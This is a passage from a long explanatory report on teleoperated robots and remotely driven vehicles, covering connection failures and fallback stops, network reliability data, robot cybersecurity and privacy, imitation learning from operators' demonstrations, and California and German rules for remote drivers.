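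When a car loses its link at 50 km/h, braking half as hard gives the driver behind more time but doubles the stopping distance from 28 metres to 56, with nobody steering. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed showing the operator the path the car would follow if it lost the link, so that the operator can keep it clear. This helps with obstacles ahead, but not with the car behind or a pedestrian who steps out after the link has failed.

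The danger mostly disappears at very low speeds. Tesla caps remote driving at 10 mph, and a car braking at 3.4 m/s² from that speed stops in about 3 metres. Tesla didn't tell Markey what the car does if the connection fails while an operator is driving.

### Enough autonomy to fail safely

A remotely driven car therefore needs some ability to drive itself. The British guideline BSI Flex 1886 calls for enough onboard automation to stop a vehicle safely when the link fails, even one that otherwise never drives itself.

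Suppose a robotaxi reaches roadworks that its self-driving software can't handle, a remote driver takes over, and the connection drops halfway through. The remote driver can no longer steer, and the car is somewhere its software wasn't designed for. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) proposes allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system on the car can bring it to a minimal risk condition without outside help. One co-author works on operational safety at Vay, so the proposal has some input from industry.

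Their rule would limit the most useful thing remote drivers do, getting cars through places the software can't manage. But stopping is a much simpler task than driving. A car braking gently from 25 mph needs about 7 seconds and 37 metres to stop, so the fallback system only has to find free space and steer into it for that long. It doesn't need to interpret a temporary traffic light or plan a route out of the roadworks.

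This weakens the argument that a company can avoid developing autonomy by hiring people to drive. The company can avoid most of that development, but it still has to build the part that works in an emergency, which needs its own sensors and testing.

### How often links fail

Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues also measured how much a second network helps. They sent 5 megabits per second in each direction, enough for one good video stream, over two mobile and two satellite networks at once. In the table, a packet from the car counts as failed if it took more than 500 milliseconds or never arrived.

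| Connection from the car | City centre | Forest road |
|---|---|---|
| One mobile network | 0.001–0.006% | 4% on one, 27% on the other |
| Both mobile networks | less than 0.01% | more than 1% |
| One satellite network | 17% on Starlink, 21% on OneWeb | 49% on Starlink, 60% on OneWeb |
| Both satellite networks | 2% | 40% |
| One mobile network and Starlink | less than 0.01% | less than 1% |

In the city, a single mobile network very rarely failed, and adding a second mainly shortened the worst delays. The slowest packet in 10,000 took 334 to 476 milliseconds on one network, and 156 milliseconds when each packet was sent over both and the car could use whichever copy arrived first. This doubles the amount of data sent. In the forest, even with two mobile networks, the connection failed more than 1% of the time, or more than 36 seconds per hour of driving. Satellite connections did poorly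 in the city because buildings blocked the signal. OneWeb dropped out for more than 20 seconds after one turn at a junction.

These results cover three days around one city. A remotely driven car with several cameras would need to send more data. Two networks can also fail together if they share a mast, a cable or a power supply, so Brettin, Salem and colleagues argue that backup networks can't guarantee a connection.

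Monitoring the link helps only if the software responds quickly. In Minneapolis, Fezeu and colleagues found that a common video-calling system took about 10 seconds to react when the network suddenly slowed. Until then it kept sending more video than the network could carry, which lengthened the delay. The phone's radio had registered the problem much sooner. Switching between two phone companies kept the total video delay below 100 milliseconds except during sudden drops. Sharing a network also adds delay. The median more than doubled when two vehicles sent laser-scanner data over the same network.

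An operator can avoid some of these problems by choosing routes carefully. On a test route in Modena, Cauchi and colleagues found gaps in the commercial 5G connection and recommend adding roadside radio units at the most critical junctions. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) describes a remote-driving service in Las Vegas that ran only with a stable connection, in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, and on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. The car can also slow down as the link gets worse, or stop once the delay passes a set threshold, but none of these measures helps much if the link fails without warning.

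Many machines may lose contact at once, even on a network with high average availability. Starlink advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%, according to Futurism's *Hefty Payload*. Uptime of 99.9% still allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, enough for a long outage of the entire network. Business Recorder's *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* reports that a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen unmanned US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour. In tests that April, the network had trouble carrying the data needed to control several vehicles at once, according to Marine Link.

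Stopping a car in traffic is riskier than letting a boat drift for a while. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries (Caixin Global, 2026), but there were minor collisions. Police suspected a "system failure", which may or may not have involved a lost link. Whatever the cause, stopping is a tolerable fallback for one car but can block roads across a city when a hundred cars do it at once.

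Outsiders can also find it hard to identify the cause of a mass stoppage. After the San Francisco power cut, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that Waymo's cars had lost mobile service, but Waymo later blamed a backlog of requests.

### Who else could use the controls

The channel an operator uses to move a machine could also let an intruder, a dishonest employee or malicious software move it. If all the machines accept commands from the same server, one break-in there might compromise the whole fleet.

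Researchers have found serious weaknesses in robots already on sale, particularly those of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites a 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database for a back door in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) identified ten weaknesses in the Go1's successor, the Go2, affecting its wireless connection, cloud service and internal software. Every unit of Unitree's G1 humanoid used the same login credentials, according to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). In that study an AI agent found the flaws by itself, which suggests that finding such flaws may soon take much less skill.

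An attacker could also use a hijacked robot against other targets. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran an AI agent on a G1 and showed that the agent could prepare attacks on other computers, including the manufacturer's cloud. They considered the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, so other commercial robots may be at least as vulnerable.

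Most of this evidence comes from one company's products, perhaps because they are cheap enough for laboratories to buy and take apart. It doesn't show how secure a typical robot is, and finding a weakness doesn't show that criminals have used it. For road vehicles, *Not an Accident* (2026) summarises attacks that researchers have demonstrated on internal networks, remote interfaces, cameras and satellite positioning. Some of these attacks deceive the sensors, so they could work even on a car that accepts no remote commands.

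The robotaxi companies described fairly standard protections to Markey. All the companies that gave technical details encrypt their links, and several require staff to log in with more than a password. Tesla's operators can connect to a car only when the software assigns them one. Waymo limits each agent's account to the functions the agent has qualified to use. These controls should make it harder for a single employee to do much damage, but the letters don't include the test results needed to judge how well they work.

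Limits enforced by the car itself may matter more. An intruder who takes over the control room can't exceed a 10 mph cap that the car enforces, but may be able to remove one enforced only by the control room's software. The car's fallback behaviour also matters for security, because anyone who can disrupt the link can trigger it. A fleet that stops in its lane whenever it loses contact is easier to turn into a roadblock than one that can drive on and park.

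### Control rooms abroad

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines an unnecessary cybersecurity risk, partly because foreign laws may apply instead of US data-protection rules. Waymo replied that its agents use company-managed devices, can't bring personal electronics onto the operations floor, and work in restricted-access buildings. It also said that its cars can reject unsafe guidance and that an outside audit of the programme covered cybersecurity.

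Markey's office doesn't cite any breach at the overseas centres, and an employee in Michigan could misuse a login too. The legal concern is more substantial, because US authorities would probably find it harder to investigate or seize evidence overseas, where outside contractors help to supervise the agents. But having centres in several places makes the service more resilient, because if one of Waymo's four sites fails, another can take over.

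### Driverless fleets also take commands

A fleet of cars with no remote operators would still need a connection to the company for software updates, new maps, destinations and orders to return. Waymo used an update to change how its whole fleet handled construction zones, and it ordered cars back to their depots during the San Francisco power cut. A malicious update could do more harm than hijacked remote driving controls, because it could affect every car at any speed.

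Aurora's Interiano told Markey that neither staff nor outsiders can remotely control its trucks on the road, because the trucks don't accept remote steering, braking or acceleration commands. That removes the most direct way of hijacking a truck, but leaves the risk of a corrupted update or a false instruction that looks safe to the software.

Live control adds some risk of its own. A company can spend days checking a software update, sign it cryptographically, try it on ten cars and install it while they are parked. But steering commands have to take effect within a fraction of a second, and the people who send them need logins that work every day. A fleet with remote drivers therefore has more to protect than one without, though staff who only give advice may add little risk.

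### Strangers behind the camera

Remote operators need to see, so strangers may look into people's cars and homes. Staff and contractors can violate privacy without any hacking. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that intimate pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached social media through contract workers hired to label them. iRobot, the manufacturer, said the testers had agreed to the recording. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private videos from customers' car cameras with each other.

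Robotaxi companies differ in what they let remote staff see. Motional's agents have no access to cameras or microphones inside the car. Waymo's agents sometimes check whether a car is occupied or clean, so at least some of them need information about the cabin. May Mobility told Markey that it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to agents once a session ends, but that it records the agents' screens for training and improvement. Those recordings presumably show much of what the agents saw.

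Even a robot that works without a human operator can compromise privacy by sending pictures to its manufacturer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user.

Privacy is harder to protect at home, because an operator tidying a bedroom has to see the bedroom. 1X, which makes the home humanoid Neo, said in 2025 that owners would approve remote sessions and could blur people and put rooms off limits. These protections are useful, but blurring a face doesn't hide a bank statement or a box of medicine. Remote assistance could reveal less than direct control if the robot sent only a cropped picture of the object it couldn't identify. Owners can decide whether to accept remote sessions, but their children and visitors may not know that someone is watching.

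## How operators' work trains the software that replaces them

When a remote operator uses a robot to fold a shirt, a computer can record what the robot's cameras saw and how the operator moved its arms. Engineers use these recordings, called demonstration data, to train software that folds shirts without the operator. Some people spend whole shifts operating robots just to produce this data.

### Learning by imitation

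Imitation learning trains software to copy what a person did. For a robot with two arms, it usually works like this:

1. An operator guides the robot through the task, either by moving a matching pair of small arms or with a headset and hand controllers.
2. Many times a second, a computer saves the camera pictures, the positions of the robot's joints and the operator's command.
3. Engineers train a neural network to predict the operator's next commands from the pictures and joint positions.
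4. The network takes over. It predicts a short run of movements, the robot carries out part of it, and the network predicts again from new pictures.

In 2023 a team led from Stanford built ALOHA, a set of four arms costing less than $20,000. The operator moved two small arms by hand and two larger ones copied them, much as in Goertz's hot cell. The robot learned tasks such as slotting in a battery from about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, with success rates of 80% to 90%. ALOHA made demonstrations cheap to collect, but each trained network could do only one task.

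Newer systems train one model on many tasks and robots. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe such a model from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up. It takes camera pictures and a written instruction such as "peel vegetables", and predicts the next 50 commands, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model predicts again. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of

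log *p*(*a* | *o*, *c*)

Here *a* is the movement in the recording, *o* is the robot's joint positions and recent visual input, *c* is the instruction, and *p* is the probability the model gives to that movement. The model's computing time also adds a delay, so Ai and colleagues simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training to keep the robot moving smoothly.

### Why small errors grow

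A skilled operator makes few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. Suppose the robot grips a shirt too far to the left. The next camera image differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the next prediction is less reliable and the robot drifts further from the recorded movements. A few seconds later, it may drag the shirt off the table.

Wrong decisions add up much faster when software can't recover from a mistake. Suppose a job takes 500 decisions and the software has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake at each one. If it always recovers immediately, it averages 0.5 wrong decisions per job. If it never recovers, so that every decision after a mistake is also wrong, it averages 107. Doubling the job to 1,000 decisions raises the average to 1 with recovery and to 368 without. Real robots fall somewhere between these extremes.

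Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in 2011. The software controls the robot, and an expert provides the right action for each situation the robot gets into, including those caused by the software's mistakes. Engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the software and repeat the process. The data then cover the situations the robot meets, and under the theory's assumptions the total error grows in proportion to the length of the job instead of the square of that length.

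It is hard for people to name the right command for a robot arm they are not controlling. Many robotics teams therefore have an operator watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong, then train the software on recordings of these interventions. This combines remote monitoring with direct control.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used this method at Physical Intelligence and found that taking over from the robot disrupts the task and that even experts do not correct robots consistently. Corrections fix large mistakes well but do little to make a robot faster.

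### Adding practice to corrections

Their solution combined corrections with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. They started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempted a task many times, sometimes with an operator ready to step in, and people labelled each attempt as a success or failure.

A second model learned from these labels to estimate how many steps remained in the job. Suppose it estimates 500 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 430. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50, so its movements were better than expected. If the second estimate were 480, they would have been worse than expected. The training data mark movements as better or worse in roughly this way, and always mark the operator's corrections as better. When the robot works, its software requests movements of the kind marked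 as better.

| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | Over 90% success after one round; 50% more items per hour after two |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 unaided and 360 with an operator's corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; twice the output per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with its collar up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

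A round of 960 box attempts would take 160 robot-hours if each lasted the full ten minutes allowed. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robots more than doubled their hourly output after this practice and failed about half as often. One robot made espresso for 13 hours.

The T-shirt results are the most interesting for the future of teleoperation because the robots improved without corrections from operators. People still had to label the attempts and reset the scene, work that is easy to overlook. *SOP* (2026), which describes a system for training robots after deployment, measures output per hour without counting the time people spend setting up the next trial.

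### How far robots get without an operator

π0.7, the 2026 model, could do much of this without extra training for each task. Ai and colleagues report that it matched the specialised espresso, box and laundry models, partly because its training data included recordings of those models at work. When they left out recordings of robots working by themselves, it performed worse. In effect, one generation of robots supplied demonstrations for the next.

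Its success rates were often above 90% on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues point out that with so much data, it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new.

They also compared the model with ten of their most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice. The task was to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, which neither the model nor the operators had done before. The model succeeded 80% of the time and the operators 80.6%. This is an impressive result, but it compares the model with people's first attempts on an unfamiliar machine, and they would probably have improved with an afternoon's practice.

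Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, set its machines a harder test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robots had never entered, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robots had to put away 13 to 15 toys, fold towels into a basket or make a bed. A partly finished job counted as a failure, as did any human intervention for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

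| System | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ALOHA, 2023 | One task per network | 80–90% on its best-known tasks |
| π\*0.6, 2025 | Tasks with extra practice | 90% or more, except on varied laundry |
| π0.7, 2026 | Tasks in its training data | Often over 90% |
| π0.7, 2026 | New tasks, or tasks new to that robot | 60–80% |
| Helix 2.5 (Figure), 2026 | Three chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% |

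The rates come from different tasks with different rules, so they cannot be ranked. Still, robots clearly do much better on practised tasks than in new situations.

A 90% success rate can be enough for a factory with someone on call, though it would be far too low for a household robot carrying a pan of hot oil. Suppose a factory robot attempts a box every five minutes and fails once every 50 minutes, and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. The fan-out formula gives (50 + 2) / 2, or 26 robots per person, before allowing for the time robots spend waiting for help.

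Commercial use has begun. Physical Intelligence's customers include Actor, whose wheel loader fills dump trucks at a site in Utah with nobody in the cab, though someone may be monitoring it remotely (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Another customer, Almond, trained a robot in four days to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Most of these robots used a model running in the cloud, and some had network trouble.

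Robot.com, the delivery-robot company formerly called Kiwibot, had placed nearly 40 wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers by June 2026, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). It was also developing a model for them with Physical Intelligence.

Even one narrow factory job can take a lot of preparation. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot that places a bag of accessories in the space left in a package. The team had to refine the hardware, the software, how the robot carried out its movements, and how they collected training data.

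### People who train robots

Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day operating a robot to pour the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). A robot that has seen only one cup in one position may fail when the cup moves, so operators repeat a task with small variations until the data cover most of them.

Companies have built sites for this work. Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, opened a 60,000-square-foot "robot school" in Fremont, California, in July 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. In China, the Shanghai company AgiBot set up a data collection site with about 100 robots, and in 2025 it released more than a million recordings covering 217 tasks.

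The recordings help explain why a company might pay for remote operation that loses money. If a humanoid with its own US operator costs $20 to $35 an hour more than a worker on site, a company that keeps the data can treat the difference as the price of an hour of demonstrations. At $30 an hour, 30,000 hours of demonstrations would cost $900,000 in labour, which is small compared with what investors are offering. Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue yet, was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

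The variety of training data matters as well as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, the model became much worse at new tasks, while removing a random fifth did far less harm. An operator's first attempt at a new kitchen task is therefore probably more useful for training than a thousandth recording of making coffee.

Operators may also coach robots in words instead of moving the arms themselves. Ai and colleagues taught π0.7 to load an air fryer by talking it through the job, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". They then used these instructions to train a second model to give them in the coach's place. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with the second model as with a human coach. The coach's work looks more like remote assistance than direct control, but it also provides the data to train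 a replacement.

### Remote operators in the home

The best-known attempt to collect training data from customers is 1X's home robot Neo. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and delivery in the United States is planned for late 2026, with operators controlling it at first (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*).

Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) describes The Wall Street Journal's October 2025 test of 1X's Neo robot, during which a voice explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." In response, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that everything the company had labelled as AI in its own video was fully autonomous. He hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026".

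A year later, the company said on its website that Neo "works autonomously by default", and that owners could book a "1X Expert" to guide it through any chore it didn't know. The Expert would finish the job and help Neo learn. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), published the same month, still described Neo as working under an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Both descriptions could be partly true if Neo handles simple requests alone but needs an operator for most chores.

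As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of how Neo has performed in customers' homes or how often owners book an Expert. The price suggests that 1X expects few bookings. At $30 an hour, $499 a month would pay for less than 17 hours of an operator's time, even if the robot cost nothing. It would pay for more hours at lower wages abroad, and 1X may accept losses to get the data.

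Homes are especially valuable for training because no two are alike. Remote sessions give 1X recordings from homes it could never reproduce in a laboratory, and customers pay to provide them. A company therefore has a reason beyond completing the chore to want these sessions. An owner deciding whether to approve one should know who will be watching and whether the recording will be used for training.

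### Videos that leave out the operator

Promotional videos are a poor guide to how much robots can do alone. Token Runner looked at ten videos from six makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous, and one from AgiBot was partly labelled. Five, from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH, did not state whether the robot was autonomous, and Token Runner could not check the one from 1X. None stated when a person was in control.

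One of the unlabelled videos, for Unitree's H2-X humanoid, shows the robot fighting off an intruder and lifting a car off a trapped person. *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the video does not show whether an operator was steering. The company's launch post on X had 14.7 million impressions.

A robot in a video without an "autonomous" label may have an operator, or it may be following a rehearsed sequence of movements, which requires neither an operator nor much ability to adapt. An "autonomous" label doesn't show how many attempts failed before the one in the video. A useful label would state the number of attempts, whether anyone intervened, whether the robot had practised in that room, and whether it was playing back a fixed sequence.

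Sales figures have the same weakness because they show demand for humanoids but not how many work without an operator. HumanoidMegaHub reports a Counterpoint Research estimate that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, with most of the growth in theme parks, shops and public venues.

### When fewer mistakes mean fewer lessons

As a robot learns from its operators' corrections, it needs less help. Each operator can then handle more robots, but each robot produces fewer corrections to learn from.

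Suppose a company has 100 robots that each work ten hours a day. At first, each robot needs help eight times an hour, and each correction takes an operator three minutes. Every 8,000 corrections provide enough data for one round of training, which halves how often the robots need help. The table shows the case where operators are always busy and no robot has to wait.

| Round | Corrections per robot-hour | Robots per operator | Corrections per day | Days to collect 8,000 |
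|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.5 | 8,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 2,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40 | 500 | 16 |

The first five rounds take 31 days. Ten rounds take 1,023 days, nearly three years, and the robots would then need help about once every 128 hours. If the fleet doubled after every round, each round would take only a day, and the company would still need 40 operators. So a company has a strong reason to deploy many robots early, even if they need a lot of help.

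The software learns to handle rare problems more slowly, because operators' early corrections mostly concern common mistakes. Suppose a glass breaks in a robot's hand once every 10,000 working hours, and the software needs 50 examples to learn what to do. If each robot works 10 hours a day, a fleet of 100 would take 500 days to produce those examples, while a fleet of 10,000 would take five.

Someone also has to notice the problem. With 2.5 robots per operator, a person may see a glass starting to slip, but with 40 they will mostly see what the robots flag, and robots can make mistakes without registering any uncertainty. If the operators catch only a quarter of the broken glasses, the 500 days become 2,000. As the robots improve, the company depends more on them to report the mistakes it still needs to fix.

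A company can speed this up by staging difficult situations. In the collar test, Amin and colleagues began every attempt with the shirt in a position that often caused the earlier model to fail. Two rounds of practice raised the success rate to 97%. But some situations are too dangerous to stage repeatedly, such as near-collisions between a robot and a toddler, and a company can only stage problems it has thought of.

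### Training without operators

Teleoperation may become less important as a source of training data. It needs a robot for every operator, while anyone with a camera can film themselves making a bed. Figure pays people to do this through an app. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, contributors in 108 countries have uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million. The app processes 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. One or two days of this video probably matches the total hours of demonstrations behind π\*0.6. However, Figure discards some of the video without saying how much, and a video doesn't record the commands a robot would need.

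The 30-home test suggests that these videos help a great deal. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots' success rate was 56% with the Index videos and 9% without them, using the same task-specific training data. The 9% may be an unusually weak comparison, because Figure trained that model from scratch. Its previous model, Helix 02, was built on existing software that could already interpret pictures and text, according to 腾讯科技. A fairer test would have built the comparison model on that software.

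Other evidence suggests that the videos reduce the need for robot data. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task-specific data, even though it was working in unfamiliar homes and Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. But Helix 2.5 still needed examples of each chore from elsewhere, so video had not replaced task-specific training.

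Physical Intelligence found that human video is more useful to a model that has already trained on plenty of varied robot data. With little robot data, the model represented human hands and robot grippers as unrelated. With more, it began to represent them in similar ways and could transfer what it had learned from people. This suggests that video supplements teleoperation more than it replaces it. Figure's results suggest the opposite, since its model learned from human video first. It is too early to tell which approach will work better.

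The case for training without teleoperation is stronger for some skills. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that the company's robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms entirely from video filmed by people wearing cameras. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and whole-body movement that was trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation. Simulation suits walking because software can model a body and a floor fairly well, and a simulated fall damages nothing. It is harder to simulate how a wet towel bunches up in a gripper. Runway, known for its video generators, has released a robot model that learned mostly from ordinary third-person video, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026).

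*Physical AI* (2026) explains that practice on real robots also reduces the need for demonstrations, though it is slow, wears out equipment and can be dangerous. It describes one method, HIL-SERL, that starts with human demonstrations and corrections and gradually withdraws them as the robot improves. The robot that learned to handle a test tube with under a minute of human help suggests that operators may have little left to do on narrow tasks.

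### Is teleoperation only a stage?

People who call teleoperation a stage on the way to full autonomy claim that operators' work improves the software and that the software will eventually manage without operators. The evidence for the first claim is very good. Robots trained on demonstrations and corrections can now fold shirts and assemble boxes at rates that would have seemed unlikely when ALOHA appeared. The second claim is plausible for repetitive work in a controlled place, where failures do little harm and the same problems recur. In unfamiliar homes, a robot that leaves 44% of its chores unfinished still needs someone to finish them.

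Companies could also stop needing operators for training and for live help at different times. If video and practice become good enough for training, companies may stop paying people to demonstrate tasks like pouring coffee but keep others on call to free stuck robots, because a video can't do that. Conversely, a factory robot might need no live help while the company still employs operators to teach it each new product.

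The stage could last much longer for work that seldom repeats. If a nuclear site cuts up a damaged tank once, the operator's recording is of little use for the next job, which may involve a different tank and different damage. A general model might learn such work from a few spoken instructions, as π0.7 did with the air fryer. But at a success rate of 60% to 80%, few sites would let it try without an operator who could take over.

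## What the law requires of remote operators

When machines depend on remote operators, lawmakers have to decide who may do the work and who is responsible for mistakes. California regulates both remote driving and remote assistance, though its requirements for assistants are much lighter. Germany's newest rules cover only remote driving but are far more detailed.

| | California, since April 2026 | Germany, since December 2025 |
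|---|---|---|
| Who may operate | Drivers need a state permit and a clean record; assistants need a driving licence and training | Trained drivers aged 21 or over, employed by the vehicle's keeper |
| From where | Foreign licences count, so staff can work abroad | Germany only |
| Machines per person | No set number | One at a time |
| Delay | The company reports its average and maximum | 200 milliseconds, above which the car must slow down |
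| Lost connection | The company describes its fallback | The car must reach a safe stop by itself |
| Traffic offences | The company gets the notice if the software was driving | The remote driver is legally the driver |

California's detailed staffing requirements are in its rules for testing. Its definitions, and what it asks about delay, also apply to commercial services.

### California's drivers and assistants

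California approved new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The legal text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, for example by steering or braking. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the vehicle encounters a situation it can't handle, and can give it new goals.

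The line between a driver and an assistant is not always clear, because the text also counts recognising objects and planning manoeuvres as parts of the driving task. An agent who tells a car that a traffic light is green is recognising an object for it in real time, so Koopman could cite the definition of a driver, while Waymo could cite that of an assistant, which expressly covers information and advice. The department probably intended Waymo's reading, since it rewrote both definitions after companies complained that they didn't match industry standards, as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains.

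Whether an operator is labelled a remote driver or an assistant matters because the requirements are very different. A remote driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that hurt or killed anyone, and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. The company must tell the department which tasks its remote drivers perform and how it assesses and reduces fatigue. An assistant needs only a valid licence, plus training and certification for each type of request they answer. The text does not require a fatigue assessment for assistants, although fatigue can also cause them to give wrong answers.

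Working hours are another gap. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of ordinary cars have no such limit. A taxi driver in the same state can't drive for more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break, and there seems to be no good reason why a remote taxi driver should need less rest.

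The department also told the Assembly's committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so in California, at least, Waymo's agents in the Philippines do not need an American one.

### What California dropped

Earlier versions included more requirements for assistants. In 2024, California DMV's *Request for Informal Feedback on Proposed Draft Regulatory Language for Autonomous Vehicles* proposed requiring them to have clean driving records. Companies would also have had to assess the maximum number of vehicles each remote driver or assistant could safely monitor, though the department didn't propose a number.

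California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) set out the formal proposal to give each assistant an individual permit, which SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, supported. The final text keeps individual permits only for drivers. It sets no maximum number of vehicles, but has companies describe how they assign requests and how they decide how many agents must be available at a given time.

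There is a reasonable case for dropping the maximum number of cars per agent, which wouldn't mean much when agents work in a pool and don't monitor a fixed set of cars. But a company can describe its staffing process accurately and still have too few agents in a blackout, and the text doesn't limit how long a car can wait after requesting help.

In one respect, the final rules give assistants more power than Waymo's description of their role suggests. Every assistant must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it stopped. The car may reject advice about how to proceed, but a company would break the testing rules if its car could also reject an order to stop. This gives the assistant part of the authority that the four-part test of human control requires. This power is most useful when someone is already watching the car, but Waymo's agents normally look only after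 a request.

### Germany's five-year trial

Germany's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025) allows remote driving of cars, vans, buses and trucks at up to 80 km/h. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. The federal motor transport authority must approve each vehicle, and a state authority must approve the area where it drives.

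A remote driver must be at least 21, have held a European licence for three years and work for the vehicle's keeper, the person or firm that runs it. The driver and the control station must both be in Germany. The driver may drive only one vehicle at a time.

The lawyer von Bodungen points out in *Germany* that the employment rule excludes outside service providers, so private owners can't hire a remote chauffeur to drive their car home. It would probably also prevent an arrangement like Kodiak's with Vay in the United States, unless the trucking firm employed the drivers or the remote-driving company became the keeper of the trucks. The rule's advantage is that the firm running the vehicle can't pass its duties towards the driver to a subcontractor.

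Several technical requirements address the weaknesses of remote driving. For cars and vans, the screens must show at least 210 degrees of the view ahead. The station must play sound from around the vehicle, which the driver can't switch off. Drivers take a breath test before their shift, and the station checks throughout that they are present and attentive. If the driver leaves the seat, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It must do the same if it loses its connection, without endangering other road users. This may be hard, because simply braking in traffic can be dangerous.

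The government's aims were mixed from the start. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), an English version of the draft, suggests that a remote driver could take over when an autonomous vehicle reaches the edge of its operating area, and also mentions remotely driven taxis and shared cars. Von Bodungen reports that the ministry first saw remote driving as a "bridge technology" on the way to full autonomy, while interest groups often treat it as a separate form of transport.

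The trial might produce evidence to settle that argument. Each keeper must commission independent research on how remote driving affects road safety and the drivers, with yearly updates and a final report after three years. Almost no public data of this kind exists for Vay's service in Las Vegas. But a small German fleet might drive too few miles to show much about serious crashes.

### What the 200-millisecond limit measures

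It is easy to mistake Germany's limit for a limit on video delay alone. It actually covers the sum of two delays:

*t*(video) + *t*(command) ≤ 0.2 seconds

The video delay is the time video takes to get from the camera to the driver's screen. The command delay is the time a signal takes to get from the driver's wheel or pedal to the motor that moves the car's steering or brakes. It doesn't include the time the motor takes to respond.

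In the research car in Luxembourg, these two delays came to about 223 milliseconds, and the steering motor, which the German limit does not cover, added about 270 more. With a slightly faster camera, the car could meet the limit and still take nearly half a second to turn its wheels in response to what the driver saw. A limit on the total delay would be better, because that is what the driver has to cope with, and it is closer to what the simulator experiments measured.

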